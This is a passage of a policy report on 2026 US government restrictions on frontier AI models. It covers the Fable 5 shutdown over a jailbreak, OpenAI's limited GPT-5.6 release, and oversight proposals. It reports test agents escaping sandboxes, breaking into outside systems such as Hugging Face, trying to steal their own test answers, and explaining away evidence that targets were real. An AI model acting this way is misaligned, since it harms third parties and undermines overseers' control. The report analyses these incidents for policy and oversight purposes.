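Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, though no government had told it to. In June the US government forced the company to take two newer models offline, and two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic | The US Commerce Department, at President Trump's direction | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
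| On what evidence | Anthropic's own tests, in which the model found thousands of serious software flaws | A jailbreak that Amazon researchers reported, and unpublished government tests | Hacking ability close to that of Mythos |
| How long it lasted | From 7 April, with no date for general release; the public got a successor with stronger safeguards, Fable 5, on 9 June | 12 June to 1 July for Fable 5; 12 to 26 June for the first Mythos 5 users to regain access | 26 June to 9 July |
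| Who kept access | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more invited in June | No customers | About 20 companies that the government had approved |
| What changed | Partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws | A stricter filter and new promises to the government | Further testing by CAISI |

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at hacking. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that by 7 April the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. To give software makers time to prepare before attackers had a similar tool, Anthropic offered the model only to members of Project Glasswing, who use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

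*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that the first 12 partners were American technology and financial firms, and that Anthropic added about 40 more in consultation with US security agencies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws by early June. Repairs were slower because someone has to confirm each flaw, report it and distribute a patch, so the count overstates how much safer the software had become. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would limit how long the head start lasted.

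The partners' results suggest that the danger was real, although calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. Anthropic consulted officials about who should get the model, so distrust between the company and the government does not explain the decision.

Distrust grew when Anthropic expanded the programme. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, wrote that the administration approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company soon after officials asked. Other press reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before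 Anthropic released Fable.

### The executive order of 2 June

In May President Trump was due to sign an order inviting labs to give the government access to their strongest models up to 90 days before wider release, but he called off the signing at the last minute. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the draft and reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks had warned him that reviews could slow American companies and might one day become compulsory. Trump said he did not want to hinder the country's lead over China. Politico reported that the heads of the top AI companies could not attend the ceremony. According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, he approved the order once he felt enough of the industry supported a 30-day period.

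The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is otherwise almost identical to the draft. It told agencies to set up the following system within 60 days, by 1 August:

1. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A lab can ask the government whether a model it is developing qualifies.
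3. If it does, the lab may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The lab and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

Keeping the threshold secret makes it harder for a lab to train a model to score just below it, and avoids telling foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat every lab alike.

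The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence. However, it leaves in place the powers that departments already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later. Even without such powers, labs that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warned in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*.

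### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. A week earlier, the company had written that it did not yet have safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work may have been nearly finished by then. Still, an official who read both statements could reasonably have wondered what had changed.

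The US government tested Fable before its public release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told officials about the launch several times and nobody had objected. Demir (2026) relayed a stronger claim, that the government had approved the launch, but the White House later said it does not give such approvals.

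Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable. Its researchers found a way to prompt the model into identifying weaknesses in software and, in one case, writing code that showed how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

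Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened on 12 June. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without explaining it. Government officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to act. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports Sacks as saying that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow.

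Part of this disagreement may be about timing. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., more than four hours after the 1 p.m. call, so officials could have spent hours arguing with Anthropic after the first deadline. But one official said those talks took place early on Friday, while Anthropic's side said it had received no earlier warning of a threat. Without a public record of the calls, it is impossible to tell who is right.

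Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which would help explain the hurry. Semafor could not establish the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

Users lost access by about 10 p.m., little more than a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent.

### Why a ban on foreigners affected everyone

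Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, said the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The department imposed the ban through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department can send one without first publishing a rule. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, which is called a deemed export. The ban therefore covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Boston or Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not those with permanent residence.

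Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it closed both models to all customers. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night to say that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

Export law probably does not cover the use of Fable, because users receive answers but never a copy of the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The regulation cited in the letter also concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, whereas the letter covered foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order had a plausible legal basis, because some of a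 model's answers might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the department lifted the controls.

The letter's main advantage for the government was speed, which came partly from skipping review by other departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through such a review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences.

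Under the order, Anthropic's American employees could keep using the models internally, but many of its foreign-born staff could not. Rozenshtein warned that barring foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### Repairs and the return of the models

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, 14 June, but two days later the talks had stalled. Officials were reportedly demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no lab knows how to build. In an interview published that Friday, Trump said he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat: "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe" (quoted in Gold, *AI regulation is a mess, and Anthropic is caught in the crosshairs*). Fable stayed offline for another 12 days.

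On 26 June, the Commerce Department first restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department lifted its controls on Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Many foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed their access.

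Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which the company gave other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could all find the same weaknesses. Every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the report's one demonstration of an attack.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to recognise the technique. The classifier blocks it in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often. The 99% figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would resist a different one.

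CAISI's opinion is known only second-hand. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first changes insufficient and that the company then made more. Both accounts could be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall and still have a gap that testers want closed. However, each source had a reason to stress the part it reported.

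### What the shutdown achieved

If Anthropic's tests are right, blocking this technique prevented very little harm, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could have got the same help from a weaker model that stayed online throughout. Outside experts who saw the research largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said the Amazon researchers had asked the kind of questions that software defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, saw some valid findings but nothing that justified such a reaction. Sacks maintained that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, but the government has not published evidence for this.

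The government has a better argument. Anthropic's comparison shows that weaker models could match what Fable produced in Amazon's report, but it doesn't show what else Fable might have produced if someone had kept using the technique. An official who had just learned of a way past the safeguards of an unusually dangerous model might reasonably want to find out before leaving the model online. That could justify a pause of a few days for testing, but two and a half weeks is harder to justify, particularly as Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the model's unusual hacking abilities.

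The jailbreak also does not explain why the department took Mythos 5 offline. Only selected partners could use that model, and it already had fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. The quarrel over Glasswing's membership is a more likely reason, and would also explain why Mythos 5 came back first, for a list of American organisations that the government had approved. Officials may simply have wanted to treat two versions of one model alike, but then it is strange that they released the less protected one four days earlier.

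Anthropic's older models remained available, so most users lost only the advantage Fable had over the next best model. Organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost more, since no other model was as good at this. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, argued that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt the people who defend against them.

The shutdown also caused problems that continued after it ended. A member of Parliament quoted by Nolan said British hospitals had been using Fable when it became unavailable. Politicians in several European countries called for less dependence on American AI. Lawfare reported that the Japanese lab Sakana began advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that labs might tell the government less about their AI systems in future,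 as the disclosure models would also predict.

Anthropic could probably have made the repair while Fable stayed online. In 2025, OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, without withdrawing the product. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access when officials first raised it. If that is true, the order's main effect was to make the company take officials seriously. The order led to a slightly better filter and a more cooperative lab, but it also disrupted customers around the world.

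### Anthropic's promises and its scale for jailbreaks

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, tell officials about them and let them test the repairs.
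- It will provide dedicated teams and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other labs on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Much of this continued what Anthropic was already doing, as American and British testers had been attacking its classifiers since at least 2025. The commitments do not set a minimum testing period or oblige the company to wait for a favourable result. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that the threat of another shutdown could interfere with the sale. The commitments are therefore weak evidence that the two sides had come to trust each other.

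The proposed severity scale deals with a more specific problem, which is that Anthropic and the administration had no agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a serious one. Anthropic published a draft in July that sorts jailbreaks into five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the total of four scores:

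| What is scored | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Even experts can work much faster |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

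If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if, for example, the jailbreak revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software or no quick repair was possible.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

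By this reasoning, the jailbreak that took two models offline would also be CJS-0, provided that Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right. Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that produced this result. The principle is still sensible, and the US government already uses a similar one for satellite pictures, where a company's restrictions depend on what its competitors sell. It also has the same weakness, because as every lab's models get better at hacking, a jailbreak that would have been alarming one year could score zero the next, even though attackers had become more dangerous.

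A shared scale could have narrowed the argument on 12 June to whether other models could do the same thing, which both sides could test. It would not have settled who decides when they disagree about the answer.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its planned launch. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to release it only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

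The comparison with Mythos was fair in at least one respect. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. But Sol did not produce a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers without help, and OpenAI judged that it fell short of the company's "critical" level for hacking. The restrictions also covered the two weaker models.

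About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. By 8 July, the administration had eased the restrictions and OpenAI had set the public launch for 9 July.

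The public therefore waited just under two weeks longer, but the government may not have caused all of that delay. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that human testers were going to spend two more weeks attacking the model before its wider launch. The government's request added little delay if OpenAI would have done that testing anyway, but caused most of it if OpenAI added the tests because it had to wait.

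Comparing OpenAI's case with Anthropic's helps show what role distrust of Anthropic played. The administration had a long record of hostility towards Anthropic, including the Pentagon's supply chain designation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit that month. Yet officials restricted both companies' models, and the public waited only about six days longer for Fable's return than for GPT-5.6. This suggests that officials were responding largely to what the models could do. Distrust better explains why they gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline and threatened it with criminal penalties, but only made a request to OpenAI. That difference could also be because Fable was already in public use and GPT-5.6 was not.

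Good relations may have earned OpenAI more notice and let it keep some customers, but they did not spare it the restrictions. Early openness alone cannot explain OpenAI's gentler treatment, since Anthropic had also briefed officials and let them test its model. The clearest difference in conduct is that OpenAI agreed when the government asked it to hold back, while Anthropic argued. Much like the regulator in Scholz's model, the administration was strict with the company that resisted and flexible with the one that complied. But that strategy works only if a firm can tell what counts as compliance, and Anthropic apparently thought it had complied by offering Fable for testing before launch.

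Fear of a shutdown like Fable's plausibly explains why OpenAI accepted customer-by-customer approval, a condition it had not expected and openly disliked, two weeks after seeing what happened to a rival that refused. That fear cannot explain why OpenAI first cooperated, because its talks with officials began before the Fable shutdown. A person familiar with the Fable order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime".

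The administration denied this. In Axios' *Scoop*, a White House official said that OpenAI had not needed permission to launch and that companies alone decide when to release their models. But later in July, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the steps in the June order. After hearing both answers, a lab would take a considerable risk by treating the next request as optional.

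## Agent incidents, new commitments and new delays, August to December 2026

In the four weeks after GPT-5.6's public launch, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked outside computer systems or people during tests. An agent is a model that carries out a long task largely on its own. All three were measuring how well models could hack and had reduced the usual safeguards to do so.

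### Who disclosed what, and how soon

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agents did | Broke out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Used an internet connection left open by mistake and entered three organisations' systems | Used internet access that the testers had allowed, and tried to trick people into accepting malicious code |
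| How it came to light | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July | Anthropic searched its old test records on 23 and 24 July | A security alert on 28 July |
| First public account | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |
| Known harm | Access to Hugging Face's systems | Stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of one organisation's data | None found |

Hugging Face had already disclosed the incident, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet about it. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported that the models were trying to steal the answers to their own test. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) covers other companies' demands for more information. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to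 ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date, then published it in August. OpenAI traced the incident mainly to a research model that it used only internally.

In September the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack, while executives pushed for faster testing (summarised in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If the report is right, haste weakened safety practice, and distrust of the government played no part.

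Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose its incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the two affected organisations the company reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic notified them and its testing partner, Irregular, on 27 July and published its account three days later. It had looked for such cases only after OpenAI's announcement, so although it published soon after discovering the incidents, the earliest had happened in April, about three months before. California's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents also starts at discovery, so it gives a lab little reason to search its records.

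Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the explanation. The models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and they would do harm to finish a narrow task. An official who relied on the first account might have concluded that a better-sealed test environment would be enough to prevent more incidents. In September Anthropic described a fourth incident and said a much wider search had found no others as serious.

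The British incident was awkward for both the government and the labs. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took actions on the live internet that it should not have taken. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says staff stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, although the activity had begun three days earlier. The institute warned GitHub, the software-sharing site the agents had used, before publishing. It admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and that it had been slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

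Labs sometimes doubt that officials are competent to handle dangerous models, and this incident gave them a reason to. However, UK AISI published an account of its mistakes within a week, and Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with it on the investigation.

### What the incidents cost

On 23 July Anthropic paused both its own and outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. Its own tests resumed sooner, and outside testing had resumed by 31 August, after at most about five and a half weeks. For several weeks Anthropic also suspended some of the riskier exercises it uses in training. Outsiders examined unreleased models less during the pause, which counts as weaker safety practice, but Anthropic paused the tests because of a real technical danger.

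Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to block internet access by default, tell the model what it may attack, and watch each run, stopping it if the model goes too far. These rules presumably apply to government testers too, so a lab is now setting safety conditions for the officials who inspect it. Testers do the monitoring themselves, so they can follow the rules without revealing secret test questions to the lab.

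Disclosure also created legal risks. Duball reported that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and that Anthropic warned in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

### The unpublished testing framework

President Trump's June executive order had told agencies to design a voluntary testing framework by 1 August. On 3 August an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House discussed it with more than ten AI companies the next day. Only the companies at the meeting would see the details, 高 (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

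The case for keeping the testing threshold secret does not apply to the procedure, because knowing how long officials may take, who decides and what happens after a bad result would not help anyone cheat. Publishing these rules would let outsiders check whether the government treats every lab alike. That was in doubt after June, and five Democratic senators asked the White House for its criteria and for the basis of its restrictions on Anthropic.

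The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a developer can withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

Reportedly, no single office was in charge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, led the work together. A lab that reaches an understanding with one of them cannot be sure the others will honour it.

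### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. Infosecurity Magazine set out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
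3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

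The accord improves on the promises that companies made to the White House in 2023, because it at least specifies who should check their work. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the results go to its board. An official who doubts what a lab says gets no new evidence unless the lab decides to share it. The accord has nothing like the shared liability and the regulator's power to close plants that support private inspections in the American nuclear industry.

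The newsletter AI Central argued that every signatory already had such controls, and that the accord committed them to less than they had publicly demanded that month. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. The accord therefore seems to lack enforcement more because Trump opposed new rules than because the labs resisted them. However, companies risk little by calling for regulation while the president opposes it.

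### Investigations, and the dispute over METR

AI Central reported that, the day after the accord, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The inquiry concerns how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed. According to the newsletter, the FTC planned to compel evidence from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the independent evaluator that had examined several of the incidents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already described the labs' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors.

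Compelling METR to give evidence would help officials verify what labs say, since METR has seen private information that it could not publish. But it could make labs less open with METR, which has access only because they allow it. The Federal Aviation Administration avoided a similar problem by having NASA collect pilots' reports.

Contact with METR was also at issue when OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI announced the dismissals on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. The researchers accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak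 reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a message to METR might have been part of Korbak's work and still have contained something that OpenAI's rules protected. Outsiders cannot judge this without seeing both the messages and the rules. Either way, employees who deal with evaluators now have reason to be careful. Evaluators depend on these employees to explain test results and tell them what to ask for, so METR can learn less from a lab even if the lab follows their formal agreement. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

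By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The Commission gained its enforcement powers under the AI Act in August, but The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers these tests.

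It is reasonable to investigate a company whose software has broken into other people's systems. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both published accounts of their own incidents before the investigators arrived, and in the disclosure models, labs reveal less when disclosure does them more harm. Regulators could reduce the risk that investigations discourage disclosure by penalising concealment much more heavily than promptly reported incidents. American aviation regulators similarly waive penalties for pilots who report honest mistakes.

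### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for an AI law and described steps Anthropic was taking on its own. The best known is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in starting to train its next model. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

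Some coverage ran this together with two other restrictions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, for example, described the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* kept the three apart:

- Anthropic will start training its next model at least six weeks late.
- It has paused the general release of some finished models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. It has given no date, so for the public this is non-deployment.
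- It limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to help develop a more capable one.

Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company was also setting up restricted groups of computers to make its model weights harder to steal.

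Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. That may be true of the immediate decision, but Anthropic had written in August that the summer's incidents made better security more urgent. No government is known to have asked for the delay.

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the original date. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the November plan or would see training begin. It also found that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay for the essay, because a false statement in a prospectus can lead to legal penalties, but it may still have wanted good publicity. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

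The delay is a useful test of the claim that long delays come mainly from governments. These are some of the American cases from 2026:

| What waited | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of a Mythos-level model | Anthropic | Nine weeks from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5 |
| Changes to the exercises used in training | Anthropic | About a month |
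| Fable 5, after its release | The US government | 19 days |
| Public release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | 13 days |
| Training of Anthropic's next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

The claim is false for these cases, since each delay Anthropic chose lasted longer than either delay the government caused. Labs have probably chosen other delays that aren't publicly known, because a lab can postpone work without telling anyone. The freeze on training exercises, for example, took place in April, and Anthropic described it publicly in August.

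The comparison has limits. The Pentagon's ban on Claude has lasted much longer than any delay in the table. A day's delay is more disruptive when customers already rely on a product, as they did with Fable, than when training has not begun. A lab that has seen the government shut down a released model also has an extra reason to be cautious, so the government has some influence on the delays the lab later chooses.

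Anthropic also seems to have gone further than its written policy required. Since February it has promised to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up much of any lead Anthropic had.

### Evaluators inside the lab

Johnson reported that staff from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". An evaluator who sees daily work is more likely to notice a risky internal model than one who receives a finished model for a week. This access could also help settle questions that tests cannot, such as whether a lab follows its own rules when a deadline is close.

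The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic had not given evaluators everything its employees can see, and neither had OpenAI, which made a similar promise. The blogger attributed this mostly to intellectual property concerns. Even an honest lab could plausibly have such concerns, since an evaluator who knows how a model was trained could help a competitor copy it.

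Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants have a stronger position than Anthropic's evaluators, because they work for the regulator and have a legal right of access, while the evaluators are there at the company's invitation. Private evaluators may be easier for a lab to accept if it distrusts the government, but an official who distrusts the lab will want to know whether the company can end the arrangement after a critical report.

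### Three proposals in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to replace invitations with legal duties, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in how much the regulator could do before something goes wrong.

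| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor or status | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Who decides on a release | The lab, unless the regulator blocks the model | The regulator, which must approve an advanced model first | The lab, unless the regulator blocks the model |
| Evidence | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Evaluations before release | Evaluations, plus government evaluators inside the labs |
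| Effect on speed | Little delay unless the regulator objects | Every advanced model waits for approval | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow, but most measures would start only after 18 months |

The FRONTIER Act would disrupt ordinary releases the least. But without binding standards, a lab might not know in advance what would lead the regulator to block a model. Anthropic and the administration had much the same problem in June, when they disagreed about how serious a jailbreak had to be to warrant action.

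The MONITOR Act would settle who decides, but its effect on timing would depend on how quickly the regulator worked. Applicants for satellite licences from the Commerce Department faced long waits despite a legal deadline. A deadline changes little unless the law also sets a default outcome for when the regulator misses it, such as automatic approval, which would favour speed, or automatic refusal, which would favour caution.

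The SAFE AI Act would produce the best evidence about internal deployment, because its evaluators would work inside the labs. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. Liability gives a lab a strong reason to prevent such incidents, but also a reason to keep quiet about those that nobody else has noticed, which would be harder with evaluators on site.

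Appeals under all three would start from the Administrative Procedure Act, which generally lets a company challenge an agency's final decision in federal court unless another law says otherwise. This would improve on the order that took Fable offline, because Congress exempted export controls from most of that act. But a lawsuit may take too long to help. Anthropic won a temporary order against the Pentagon's designation in 17 days but waited more than five months for a full ruling, and a lab may have replaced the disputed model by then. A quick appeal to independent technical experts would be more useful for a dispute about test results.

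A regulator in the Commerce Department could be too friendly to AI labs, because Commerce already asks CAISI, its testing centre, to act as the industry's main contact. It could also be too hostile to Anthropic, the target of the department's June order.

Amodei's outline is stricter than the White House accord. It would require testing by the government or by organisations the government licenses, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as public release. Labs would initially have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more powerful one. Few companies ask for rules that could stop their main product, but Anthropic may reasonably prefer a strict law that also applies to all its competitors, because officials have already imposed both a ban and a shutdown on it at their discretion.

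### Would such rules protect large labs or slow useful releases?

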